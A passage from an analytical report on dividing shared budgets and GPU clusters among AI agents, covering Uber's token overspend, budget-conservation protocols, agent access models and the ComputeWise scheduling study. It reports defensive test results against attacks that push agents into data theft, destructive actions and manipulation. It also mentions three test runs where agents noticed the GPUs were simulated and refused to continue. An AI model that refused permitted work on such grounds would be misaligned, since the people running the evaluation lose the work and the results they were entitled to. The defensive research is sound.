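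Risk and reversibility explain the top of the table somewhat better. Acquisitions are usually large and hard to undo, and chief executives delegate them least. But a new factory is also hard to undo, and investment comes last in the table. Graham and colleagues attribute the order to differences in information. Chief executives know most about possible acquisitions, but they depend on people lower down to know which machines or projects deserve money. This explanation fits all five rows better than the others do, though the last four rows differ by only about three percentage points. The survey did not record the size or risk of individual decisions, so it cannot directly test whether either affects delegation.

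Differences between firms are also evidence against rivalry as an explanation for delegation. In firms with more than two business segments, the odds of a higher level of delegation were about 49% greater than in simpler firms. In firms with annual sales above a billion dollars, they were more than double. More segments mean more claimants on the same capital, so if rivalry explained delegation, chief executives of firms with more segments should have delegated less. Graham and colleagues attribute the opposite result to overload, since one person cannot follow everything in a large firm. Chief executives with more than eight years in the job, who presumably know more, delegated less.

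Graham and colleagues cite two studies with contrary findings. In a survey of 438 Italian metalworking firms, Colombo and Delmastro found that plants had less say over staffing and capital spending when their company had several plants. McElheran found that American manufacturers delegate technology purchases less as they grow. Competition for a common budget could explain both results, but so could a wish for compatible equipment across plants.

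A more basic limitation is that the survey question, about who on the management team has the most input, does not distinguish between two arrangements that matter for the rivalry rule. A chief executive may delegate capital allocation to the finance director, who then decides between the divisions. That is consistent with the rule, which only requires that a claimant not settle its own claim against others. It would be inconsistent if the division heads simply took what they wanted. The answers also record executives' opinions at a single time, so they cannot establish causes.

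When choosing between projects, nearly 79% of the American chief executives surveyed considered a project's ranking by net present value (its expected future cash in today's money, minus its cost) important. About 71% named the reputation of the division's manager, and 48% named gut feel. Only 7% wanted an even balance between divisions. Just under 10% admitted that corporate politics mattered, compared with 23% of finance chiefs in a parallel survey. A company that sends an agent's request for a rivalrous resource to a person should expect this kind of judgement rather than a calculation.

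### Permissions that change with use

Access-control researchers have tried to build the logic of a budget into permissions themselves. Park and Sandhu call their version usage control. Its main novelty is the mutable attribute, which changes as a consequence of access, whereas only an administrator can change an ordinary attribute. One of their examples is a customer who pays for digital content from prepaid credit:

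allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

The system checks that the buyer's credit covers the price and then deducts the price. A buyer with 12,000 dollars of credit who orders the 9,000-dollar microscope has 3,000 dollars left, which is not enough for the freezer.

In this example the credit is an attribute of the buyer, which would not protect a shared fund. Two scientists with 10,000 dollars of credit each could together commit 20,000 from a laboratory fund that held 12,000. The balance has to be an attribute of the fund, which the model permits because objects can have mutable attributes too. The system must also check the balance and deduct the spending in one indivisible step. Park and Sandhu mention locks for this purpose but leave the details to whoever builds the system.

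Usage control can also withdraw permission while someone is using an object. In one example, ten people may use an object at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system ends the session that started earliest. Variants end the session that has been idle longest, or the session of the user with the most accumulated time since the start of the fiscal year. The newcomer displaces someone without asking anybody, but whoever wrote the policy has already chosen who gives way. This works for a software licence or a machine that the system can reassign, but not for money that someone has already spent.

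The arrow in these formulas means that the condition is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. Park and Sandhu chose this to let administrators add other requirements, so usage control suits the weak form of the rivalry rule. The prepaid-credit test still covers only supply and the amount requested. Demand could be added as what the model calls a condition, a fact about the environment such as system load, but somebody would have to measure it.

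A different approach puts the limit in the credential, a digitally signed statement that its holder may do something. Software can copy an ordinary credential and present it any number of times, so a customer could use one proof of payment for many jobs. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), built credentials that are used up. They used linear logic, in which proving a conclusion uses up its premises. Once Alice has used the statement "Alice may open the door once" to prove that the door should open, she cannot use it in another proof.

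Each credential names a ratifier, a server that enforces this limit across many computers by counting the credential's uses and refusing any beyond the permitted number. Deciding when to count a use was difficult. A system may try many combinations of credentials before it finds one that satisfies the policy, so counting every attempt would waste most of the permitted uses. If uses were counted when the door's computer checked the proof, the same proof could be valid at noon and invalid a minute later. Bowers and colleagues instead had the system finish the proof, obtain the ratifiers' consent, and only then present it. They borrowed methods from contract signing so that a buyer does not lose the money for a cinema ticket when another necessary permission fails to arrive.

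The overhead of keeping count seems manageable. In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning kept the record in a database that their file system checked at each access, and they found no significant slowdown. Linear logic can also enforce separation of duties, according to *Modal and linear techniques for access control logic* (Abadi, Garg and Langworthy, 2009). The general idea is that a person's authority is treated as a premise that one signature uses up, so the same person cannot supply the second signature.

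With spendable credentials, a ratifier limits how many times each credential can be used, but doesn't stop managers from issuing too many credentials. If a company has 10 laptops and its managers issue 11 single-use credentials, one employee with a valid credential will get no laptop. Someone must therefore keep the number of credentials in line with the stock, just as an agency must keep its laboratories' limits within its apportionment under the Antideficiency Act.

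### Access models for agents in 2026

Recent access models for company agents mostly limit what an agent may access and for how long. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, proposes that each task receive its own short-lived credential, such as permission to read three named tables for ten minutes. The system checks every action against the task and what the agent has already accessed during it. The Trust Ratchet removes permissions after certain events and never restores them during the task. For example, an agent that reads a protected ledger may lose permission to send data outside the company.

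The Trust Ratchet is close to usage control, because past actions change present authority. However, it changes authority mainly in response to data exposure, and only within one task. If two tasks each had permission to start 50 cloud machines, starting machines in one would not reduce the other's permission, even if the company had only 60 machines.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, focus on delegation. Their framework records who authorised each agent, requires every further delegation to be narrower, and attaches conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or a requirement to run on secure hardware. It extends relation-based access control, which grants permission through relationships, such as owning a document or belonging to a team. The basic check is whether the user has the right relationship to the object. Using the object does not change that relationship, so the user can pass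 the check repeatedly, as with a role permission. A developer could supply a remaining balance as one of the conditions, but another part of the system would have to deduct each purchase from it.

A draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation comes closer to the logic of an obligation. It distinguishes analysis and recommendation from execution, and holds that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes its surroundings. It also recommends checking authority at the moment of action, partly because earlier actions may have changed what is still permitted. An agent could therefore compare microscopes without exercising authority, but would need a fresh check when it placed the order. The draft sets out principles and does not specify a ledger. Research systems that count what agents consume, such as Pollard, treat the budget as a limit separate from a person's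 or an agent's role.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a product in which Claude works in a shared chat channel under its own accounts. Administrators set permissions for each channel, and by default anyone in the channel can ask Claude to act. A member who cannot open a code repository can still have Claude read it if the channel's permissions allow. On some plans, administrators can also use roles to restrict who can use Claude. Anthropic plans to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access, much like issuing a single-use credential.

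These controls determine what the agent can access and who can direct it, but they do not divide a limited resource among the people in the channel. If four colleagues share an agent whose account may run 100 database queries an hour, one of them can ask for a report that uses all 100. The agent stays within its limit, but the other three cannot use it to query the database until the next hour. Preventing this would require a limit for each person as well as for the agent, and a record of whose request used each query.

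## A company's AI budget shared by many agents

An account that many people's agents spend from has the same problem as the shared query limit. In 2026, staff at Uber used up a year's AI budget in about four months.

### What happened at Uber

Uber set its 2026 budgets in November 2025. In December it gave staff Claude Code, according to Tech Brew, and it encouraged heavy use with internal leaderboards that ranked engineers by their AI use. Providers usually charge for such tools by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A few months into 2026, chief technology officer Praveen Neppalli Naga said in The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* that the budget was "blown away already".

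Press reports disagree about which budget this was. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, describes it as the budget for AI coding tools. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, calls it the IT budget, which would be far larger and is probably a mistake. Neither Naga nor Uber's finance chief gave a dollar figure. InfoQ (2026) reports that individual developers' costs had reached $2,000 a month by early 2026, and IET puts the engineering team at 5,000 people. If every engineer had cost that much, the bill would have been $30 million a quarter, or about 3% of the $951 million that Uber spent on research and development in the first quarter. The real figure could be much lower, since $2,000 may describe only heavy users. Either way, Uber had used up one line of its budget but was not close to running out of money.

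The best evidence of what followed is Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 6 May. Finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said that Uber had underestimated AI tools in November, that new models had arrived in December, and that it had since put in more money. Uber was trading off the extra spending against growth in headcount. The spending therefore seems to have displaced managers' requests for new staff, but the extent is unclear because the executives did not say how many jobs were involved. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi also expected each employee to get more done with AI, so Uber might have slowed its hiring even if it had money to spare. Nobody on the call described engineers losing access to the tools.

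Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, with spending on one tool not counting against another, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget* adds that employees can track their use on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit. This system is close to the rivalry rule, since each person has a share and an allocator decides on anything beyond it. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also capped employees' use.

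Uber's individual spending limits don't cap the total, though. An engineer with two tools can spend $3,000 a month, so 5,000 such engineers could spend $15 million a month. The possible total rises with every new user, and Uber reported in August that weekly users of its agents had grown sevenfold since February.

Total spending has nonetheless been roughly stable since April, at the higher level, while agents made 9.4 times as many weekly requests in August as in February. Uber's engineers treat the bill as six numbers multiplied together: how many people use the agents, how many sessions each person runs, how many turns a session takes, how often each turn calls the model, how many tokens a call uses, and what a token costs. They want the first two to grow and try to lower the other four. According to Mills, Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models, caps interactive sessions at 400,000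 tokens, and shows engineers the running cost of a session. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026), Naga credits this engineering work and denies that Uber restricted access. But the caps came in during the same months, and Uber's figures don't separate the two effects.

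The two common rules, risk tiers and reversibility, would have done little to prevent the overspending. A single request to a model is cheap and a programmer can easily undo the edits it produces, so a risk tier would have allowed nearly all the requests, as would a reversibility rule applied only to the edits. A stricter reversibility rule would have also covered the money spent on tokens, which can't be recovered, but it would have required approval for every request and made the agents useless. Under the rivalry rule, each engineer's agents could have spent up to a share of the budget and would then have had to stop and ask. The finance department would have faced the question earlier, but it might well have given the same answer, since it did raise the budget.

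### Where the boundary lies

As with the office laptops, whether buying tokens is rivalrous depends on whose demand counts. Suppose an agent spends $600 when its team's AI budget has $1,000 left and colleagues want $800 of it. Only $200 was spare, so the agent has used $400 that its colleagues wanted. If the finance department then moves $400 into the AI budget from money that managers had wanted for hiring, the colleagues can still spend their $800, but the managers have $400 less for hiring.

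| Boundary | Displacement |
|---|---|
| Customers of the AI provider | None, if the provider can serve everyone at its price |
| The team's AI budget before the transfer | $400 of colleagues' use |
| The whole company after the transfer | $400 of hiring |

Moving money into the AI budget eases the shortage for colleagues but leaves less for managers who wanted to hire. Unlike the AI provider's other customers, these managers have a claim on the company's money.

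The first row describes the token market of recent years fairly well. Rogelberg cites an index showing that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on large language models has doubled since late 2025. Heavy buyers have evidently not priced everyone else out. The row would change if a provider ran short of chips and began to ration its customers' usage.

### Whether a price is enough

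An economist might object that a price makes the rivalry rule unnecessary. Anyone who takes a scarce good, such as a loaf of bread, has to pay for it and will do so only if it is worth more to them than the money, so no allocator needs to approve the purchase. The seller can use the proceeds to supply more.

This works when the buyer bears the cost. An engineer at Uber chose how many tokens to use, and Uber paid. The price to the engineer was close to zero, and arguably below zero because the leaderboard rewarded consumption. An agent bears no cost unless somebody writes one into its instructions or limits. A lower market price does not help much either. Rogelberg notes that economists have compared the fall in token prices to William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had raised the consumption of coal.

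A company can fix the incentive by giving each team its own budget and charging it for what its agents use. A team that overspends on tokens then has less to spend on other things. This is a good arrangement, but the company still needs an allocator to decide how much each team gets. Each team's budget is a share in the sense of the rivalry rule. The original problem returns within a team as soon as two of its agents draw on the same account.

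The Uber case partly supports one version of the objection. If every token earns more than it costs, and the company can easily find the money, then a budget is only a forecast of spending. Stopping an agent when it reaches that amount would lose value and protect nobody. Krishnamurthy's decision to add money after better models arrived looks like a correction to such a forecast. But Uber's executives could not show that the tokens were earning their cost. Angelo reports that in May chief operating officer Andrew Macdonald said the company could not yet link its AI use to more useful features for consumers. With returns this uncertain, somebody still has to choose between spending on tokens and hiring new staff.

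The rivalry rule allows an agent that stays within its share to waste all of it. Prices discourage this waste because showing engineers the cost of a session gives them a reason to use less, which leaves more for others before anyone reaches a limit.

### Stopping an agent when the money is gone

Giving an agent a share of the budget protects others who use that budget only if software stops the agent at its limit. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. Of these, 21% rely entirely on monitoring after the fact, such as reading logs. Another 30% use caps built into their AI platforms, 25% have built their own gateways to intercept runaway agents, and a quarter send heavy work to cheaper models.

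The four answers add up to about 100%, so respondents probably gave one each. Sending work to a cheaper model slows spending but does not stop it, so the proportion of companies without a hard stop could be as high as 46%. It would be lower if some of those companies also have caps that they did not mention. The survey is small, and 21% of respondents is only about 22 companies. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. The gap between large enterprises (18%) and smaller ones (23%) is too small to be meaningful. The survey also measures which controls companies have, not how often their agents have overspent.

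Agrawal, Cao and colleagues at Databricks, a data company that sells such a gateway, describe separate daily and monthly budgets for coding agents. The daily budget limits what a runaway agent can spend overnight. Engineers can raise their own budgets without waiting for approval, which saves time but lets them decide their own claims on the company's shared budget. Under the rivalry rule, the company would need to cap those increases at amounts it had already agreed to give up.

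### How two agents overspend one budget

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100 dollars, and neither may spend more than the balance. The first agent reads a balance of 100 dollars, and the second reads the same balance before the first has spent anything. Each then spends 60 dollars, for a total of 120. Both agents obeyed the rule according to the balance they had read. Programmers call this double spending, because both agents spent the same 20 dollars.

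A hold prevents the agents from overspending the shared budget. When the first agent asks for 60, the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. When the second agent asks for 60, only 40 is free, so it can take the 40, wait, or go to the allocator. US agencies reserve funds before signing an order for the same reason, and shops place similar holds on stock.

Once the first agent has made its purchase, the system settles the hold by charging the actual price and releasing the rest. Holds are useful for AI models because the cost of a request depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows exactly until the model has written it. If a request usually costs 1 dollar but could cost 5, a cautious system holds 5, charges 1 and releases 4. Until the release, those 4 dollars can block other agents' requests even though the first agent never spends them. Without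 a hold, a single request can exceed the limit before its cost is known.

Delegation adds another way to overspend. Suppose a coordinating agent with 100 dollars lets a helper agent spend up to 60. If the coordinator does not subtract the 60 from its own balance, the two can spend 160. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* notes that one existing format for delegated authority includes a dollar ceiling that narrows at each step but keeps no running balance. Two helpers can then hold the same narrowed permission when there is money for only one of them. A similar error can occur when two helpers pass their results to a reviewing agent. If both report the same 20 dollars, the reviewer can count it twice and treat it as 40.

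### When a helper crashes

Suppose the coordinator moves $60 of its $100 to a helper. The helper spends $25 and gets a receipt, then sends a $15 payment but crashes before a reply arrives. How much of the remaining $35 may the coordinator take back, and when?

Making all of it available to the coordinator after a few minutes of silence risks overspending. The coordinator would then have 75 to spend. If it spent that and the payment of 15 went through late, the total would be 25 + 75 + 15 = 115, even though every calculation along the way would have looked correct. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* gives a smaller example, in which two workers may make one paid request each. The first worker's request seems to fail, so its controller refunds the unit, and the second worker spends it on an extra request. If the first request then completes, the workers have made three paid requests on a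 grant of two.

The remedy is to separate money that the helper never committed from money whose fate is unknown.

| Event | Free with coordinator | Held by helper | In doubt | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator starts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper receives 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper spends 25 and gets a receipt | 40 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Helper sends a payment of 15 and crashes | 40 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
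| Coordinator shuts out the helper and recovers its unused money | 60 | 0 | 15 | 25 |

Each row adds up to 100. The 20 dollars can return fairly soon if the helper's stored records show that it had not committed the money and the helper cannot resume and spend it. The protocol prevents that spending with a generation number. The coordinator raises the number, and the gateway that handles all payments rejects requests that carry the old one.

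The 15 dollars must stay where they are until there is evidence of whether they were spent, and silence, however long, is not evidence. If a receipt turns up, the money counts as spent. If the payment system's own records prove that the payment did not happen and no longer can, the money returns to the coordinator. If nobody can ever find out, the system may write the money off but may not spend it again.

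Before sending a payment, the helper saves a signed permit and moves the money into the "in doubt" column, which the protocol calls quarantine. If it sent the payment first and crashed before saving these changes, there would be no record that anything was outstanding. Each payment also carries a fixed key, so that a receiver that gets the same request twice can recognise the repeat.

The full bookkeeping condition is:

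available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

This shows that nobody has created money, but not that the records match real payments. A second condition therefore requires that each real payment have exactly one recorded operation, and that confirmed charges plus the maximum possible total of unconfirmed charges stay within the budget.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* proves that the protocol stays within budget despite crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. The proofs assume that every paid action goes through the gateway, that stored records survive a crash, and that receipts are authentic. The researchers also explored small versions of the design with two independent checking programs, and crashed two cooperating processes at moments likely to cause errors. The protocol stayed within budget in every sequence they tried. When they planted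 faults, including the refund after a timeout, the tests caught them. None of this involved a live language model or company system, so the results support the protocol's logic but don't show its overhead in daily use.

One of the proofs sets a limit on any such system. Suppose two agents lose contact with each other while one unallocated dollar remains. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so if both are allowed to keep spending, they may spend it twice. An agent that is out of contact can safely spend only money already allocated to it alone. The rivalry rule lets an agent act within its share to spare people from constant requests, but shares are also necessary for this technical reason. The drawback is that money may sit idle, since one agent can run out while the other has plenty and cannot be reached.

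The protocol does not decide who should get the money. It has no figure for colleagues' demand, and finding the best way to divide a budget is not one of its designers' aims. Its caution can even leave people with less to spend, because nobody can use the 15 dollars in doubt until the question is settled. A person who can check the bank account may settle it in a minute, while the software must keep the money in quarantine for weeks.

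### One budget for cost and damage

A budget can also count things other than money. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a record that follows authority from a person to an agent and on to its helpers, with six ceilings:

- delegation depth, or how many times agents may pass the task on
- cumulative blast radius, a running total of potential damage
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data involved
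- combinations of actions across different domains
- compute cost

The system sets the limits when a session starts, and the agent cannot negotiate them. They can fall as the task passes from agent to agent, but never rise. A helper's usage count starts at what its parent has already used, so an agent cannot get a fresh allowance by delegating.

To limit an agent's blast radius, an administrator scores each resource from 0 to 1 for the damage the agent could do with it. Suppose the ceiling is 1.0 and the agent has used 0.6. It can still reach a test database scored 0.1, but not a customer database scored 0.5, because only 0.4 remains. A helper started then begins with 0.6 already used. Muruaga proves that no agent in such a chain can reach more than the agent above it. The proof compares each agent with its parent, so it does not by itself cover two helpers working side by side. If each inherited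 0.6 and used another 0.4, the true total would be 1.4. To stay within the ceiling, they would have to update one common counter, as the two agents with 100 dollars did.

The six ceilings combine all three rules. The limit on irreversible effects is a reversibility rule with a quota, and the limit on blast radius replaces a fixed risk tier with a running total. The running total eventually stops a series of slightly harmful actions, whereas an ordinary tier scheme might approve a hundred of them one at a time. Of the six ceilings, only the one on compute cost clearly concerns a rivalrous good. When an agent uses up its allowance of irreversible emails, other agents can still send theirs, because the allowance reflects how much risk the principal will accept and is not a share of a limited supply.

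Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 test cases, including three public collections of attacks on agents. In one set of tests, he assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and he inserted the harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, one of the collections, the rate of successful data theft fell to zero in all four domains, from between 75% and 100%. A check against the declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. On an idle machine, 99% of decisions took less than a quarter of a millisecond. The protection reduced usefulness by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings he tried.

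These are good results against attackers, but they come mainly from the ban on dangerous combinations and the check against the task. They do not show that a ceiling on compute cost leaves enough of the budget for colleagues. Each ceiling also applies to only one session. Uber's agents carry out more than 30,000 tasks a day. If each task were a session with a $2 ceiling, the agents could spend $60,000 a day unless every session first drew its $2 from a common balance.

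## Research agents on a shared GPU cluster

An agent that runs machine-learning experiments can spend far more on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, than on tokens. Research groups usually share GPUs in a large cluster of connected machines, so one group's agent can keep another group waiting. The best measurements of how agents use GPUs come from a study in which agents did not share them.

### The ComputeWise study

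*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026), a study mostly by Salesforce researchers, gave agents nine research tasks, each with four GPUs except one with eight. Three tasks asked for a complete table of results, so the agent had to run every job, and one job took 8.1 hours, far longer than the rest. The briefs for the other six gave a decision rule, so an early result could make later jobs unnecessary. For example, one task asked which methods of compressing a language model's working memory kept its score within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every test, so a method that failed a 22-minute test didn't need the 8.1-hour one.

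No agent touched a real GPU. The agent's script started as an ordinary program, but the simulator recognised the GPU work, waited as long as a recorded run had taken, and returned the recorded numbers. An eight-hour job still took eight hours. The recordings also fixed the right answer in advance, so the researchers could compare how long agents took to reach it. (Three runs ended when the agent worked out that the GPUs were simulated and refused to go on.)

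The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, against a careful schedule for each task. They wrote or computed the schedules themselves, knowing how long each job would take, information that wasn't in the briefs. This makes the agents look somewhat worse than they would beside a real engineer. No engineer did the tasks in the paper, although *The AI Bill You're Not Watching*, a company blog post (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), describes the test as a comparison with a human engineer.

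Half of the 125 runs with a usable time took at least 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and 32 took at least twice as long. Of the GPU time that agents held, 52% went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unneeded work, and 26% was idle. These figures are not estimates of waste in ordinary research, because the researchers screened 28 realistic designs, dropped twelve on which agents wasted too little time, and kept nine where the waste persisted.

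### Fifty training runs for one decision

In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. The rule was to adopt an optimizer only if it trained at most 25% longer than the baseline and its loss, a measure of error, was lower by a set margin. The files listed fifty training runs, five for each candidate and five for the baseline.

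Half an hour of training was enough to show that eight of the nine candidates could not pass. A careful schedule stops those eight early and finishes ten runs, which takes 4.0 hours. Opus ran all fifty runs to the end and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours.

Using four GPUs for 19 hours, or 76 GPU-hours, cost about $520 at the cloud price of $6.88 per GPU-hour. The tokens cost about $2. The fifty runs used roughly 71 GPU-hours, but applying the rule required only 15.4. The other 55 or so GPU-hours, which cost about $380, went to training that could not change the decision. This would have looked good on a dashboard, because the GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

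Opus had some excuse, since the files listed five runs per optimizer. But if it had started all fifty runs and stopped each one as soon as its outcome was clear under the rule, the job would have taken 6.5 hours.

### Why the simple fixes failed

Pakhomov and colleagues tried three simple fixes on two smaller Claude models: asking the agents to finish as fast as possible, telling them to keep every GPU busy, and giving them a scheduler, a program that starts queued jobs on free GPUs. Asking for speed gave a median of 1.43 times the careful schedule, over only eight usable runs.

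| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | Given a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Work the answer did not need | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Both fixes reduced the idle time they targeted, but that was only about a fifth of all idle time. Most of the rest came from starting a long job late, so that it was still running on one GPU after the others had run out of jobs. The scheduler started jobs in the order the agent submitted them, and one brief listed the 8.1-hour job 36th of 40.

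Neither fix told the agent which jobs were necessary for the answer, and an agent trying to fill every GPU has a reason to start all of them. In the optimizer task, three of the six agents working without either fix launched fewer than the fifty training runs, while all twelve agents given a fix launched 49 or 50. The paper's figures show that most of the idle time remained, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that agents eliminated it by running unneeded experiments.

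Both fixes worked well on simpler lists of jobs, where the agent needed every result. The fixes had already failed on the nine tasks during screening, so the study can't show how often they would be enough.

A harness (the instructions and software around a model) worked much better. Before anything runs, the agent writes a plan in which it quotes the decision rule and explains what each job is for. Some jobs are checks, chosen because they could rule out a candidate with the least compute, and the candidate's other jobs wait until it passes them. A program then starts the jobs, prioritizing those that would otherwise delay completion, and wakes the agent when a result needs judging.

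In the compression task, the program reported after half an hour that one method had scored 59.96, against 62.42 for the uncompressed model. The agent rejected the method seven seconds later, and the program cancelled the method's remaining jobs, including the 8.1-hour one. The agent's whole run took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the same model without help.

Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the extra time compared with the careful schedules. It did better with Claude models (about 90%) than with GPT-6 Astra (63%) or GPT-6.1 Sol (48%). The researchers had tuned it on the same nine tasks, so it may do less well on other tasks.

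### Waste and displacement

Each agent had its GPUs to itself until it answered, so an idle hour tied them up as much as a useful one. Waste is the GPU time an agent took beyond what its task needed. The agent displaced other people only if they were waiting for those GPUs, which the study doesn't measure.

Suppose a cluster has eight GPUs, and an agent takes four of them at 09:00 for the optimizer task. At 10:00 a colleague submits a job that needs four GPUs. The four that the agent didn't take are either free or busy with another group's job until the next afternoon.

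| Agent's use | Colleague starts if the other four are free | Colleague starts if the other four are busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Careful schedule, 4 hours | 10:00 | 13:00 |
| Opus's run, 19 hours | 10:00 | 04:00 the next day |

Opus's run wastes 60 GPU-hours in both columns. When the other four GPUs are free, the colleague has enough capacity, so displacement is zero and the waste only costs money. When they are busy, the colleague waits 18 hours, of which 15 come from waste and three from work the agent needed to do.

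An agent's efficiency therefore doesn't determine whether it displaces people. The displacement formula gives four GPUs for both the careful schedule and Opus's run on the full cluster, because it counts only the GPUs displaced at one moment. To compare the two, an allocator also has to consider how long the colleague waits.

If a cluster assigns each GPU to one job at a time, unneeded training also keeps colleagues from using a GPU that would otherwise return to the shared pool. On such a cluster, telling agents to keep every GPU busy could make colleagues worse off, since that instruction shifted about five percentage points of GPU time from idle to unneeded work.

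### How clusters divide their GPUs

Cluster operators have rationed shared machines for decades using quotas, priorities and records of past use. A quota limits how much a group can use at once, so it is a share under the rivalry rule. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total, where each group's quota depends on its project. Some systems also let teams lend out unused quota, as described in Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE*.

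Google's Borg system comes close to the rivalry rule. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) explain in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* that Borg uses quota to decide which jobs to accept and priority to decide which of them to run. Google limits quota for important services to what the machines can supply. Every user has unlimited quota at priority zero, but Borg runs those jobs only on capacity that others leave and can stop them when a more important job needs the machine. Users can therefore take spare capacity without asking, but they need an assigned share to take more.

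Fair-share scheduling works without a fixed limit. In Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, each waiting job's priority is a weighted sum of factors such as its time in the queue, its size and its owner's past use. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, jobs from accounts that have used less than their share go first, and heavy users' jobs run when the machine would otherwise be idle. By default, past use loses half its weight every seven days. If a site measures use in GPU-hours, Opus's 76 would count as 38 after a week and 19 after two.

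Members of a group often share one fair-share score, so a wasteful agent pushes its teammates down the queue even if it never exceeds the group's quota.

NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, charges projects for the machines a job makes unavailable to others, whether or not the job uses them. Under its *QOSes and Charges*, NERSC would charge 19 node-hours for a regular job that held the same four GPUs for 19 hours (a node is one machine with four GPUs). It would charge four for the careful schedule. If the user agreed that NERSC could stop the long job any time after the first two hours, the charge for the full 19 hours would be 2 + 17 × 0.25 = 6.25 node-hours. Projects that have used up their allocation can still run jobs free at very low priority.

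The regular charge is the same on a quiet night as on a busy afternoon, so it reflects the resources a job uses but not the other jobs it displaces. The discount comes closer to charging for displacement, because users get it by agreeing to let their jobs give way to others.

### Does preemption make a job reversible?

Preemption means stopping one job so that another can use its machines. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had submitted one four-GPU job that the scheduler could stop after two hours, and the colleague had higher priority. The colleague would start at 11:00 rather than 04:00 the next day, waiting one hour instead of 18.

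Preemption therefore frees the GPUs but, like cancelling the meeting room booking, can't give back the lost hour. The agent or its principal can always cancel the job, but if neither does so while a colleague is waiting, preemption lets the scheduler end it.

When one job preempts another, the owner of the stopped job loses time or work. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, Slurm can suspend a job and resume it later, put it back in the queue, or cancel it. A suspended job is only delayed, but a requeued job loses any work done since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress) and starts from the beginning if it has none. Slurm gives no notice by default, although the University of Chicago promises users five minutes' warning in its *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*.

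On the larger Meta cluster, 10% of jobs ended in preemption. Kokolis and colleagues estimate an average loss of half an hour of work per preemption, assuming jobs save their progress hourly. They also describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that hit machine failures and went back into the queue 35 times. Its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times. An agent that automatically resubmits a failing job at high priority could cause similar preemptions, and cancelling its job afterwards would not restore the work the other jobs lost.

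Preemption also works poorly against many short jobs. Opus's training runs lasted between 68 and 142 minutes, so if each job were guaranteed two hours, most would finish before the scheduler could stop them. The colleague's access to GPUs would then depend on the order of the queue.

### What each rule requires before a job starts

As with the cloud job, a reversibility rule would usually let the agent start without asking. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, for example, advises users to require approval for destructive or irreversible commands. A stricter version that treated spent GPU-hours as irreversible would require approval for every job, just as it would for any use of tokens.

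Other universities treat job submission as a class of action that always requires human approval, much like a risk tier. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* bans agents from submitting jobs without the user's explicit approval. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes software on the University of Southern California's clusters that prompts the user before each submission, because submitting a job affects more than the user's own work.

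| Situation | Reversibility rule | University approval rules | Rivalry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the GPUs are free and nobody is waiting | Runs | Asks the user | Runs |
| The cluster is full and the job joins the ordinary queue | Runs | Asks the user | Submits, and the scheduler decides |
| The agent wants to go ahead of other people's jobs | Runs, unless the rule counts their lost work | Asks the user | Asks whoever sets priorities |

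The university rules assign approval to the wrong person, at least where rivalry is concerned. The user who approves the job is the agent's principal and wants the job to get the GPUs. A user can spot an oversized request but has no authority to decide that another group should wait.

On a well-run cluster, the scheduler is the allocator and follows policies set by administrators. An agent that joins the ordinary queue has already referred its claim to the allocator, so the rivalry rule requires no human approval. A person would have to decide only if the agent wanted a larger quota or a higher priority. This could avoid many approvals, though it would not stop agents from wasting GPU time within their share.

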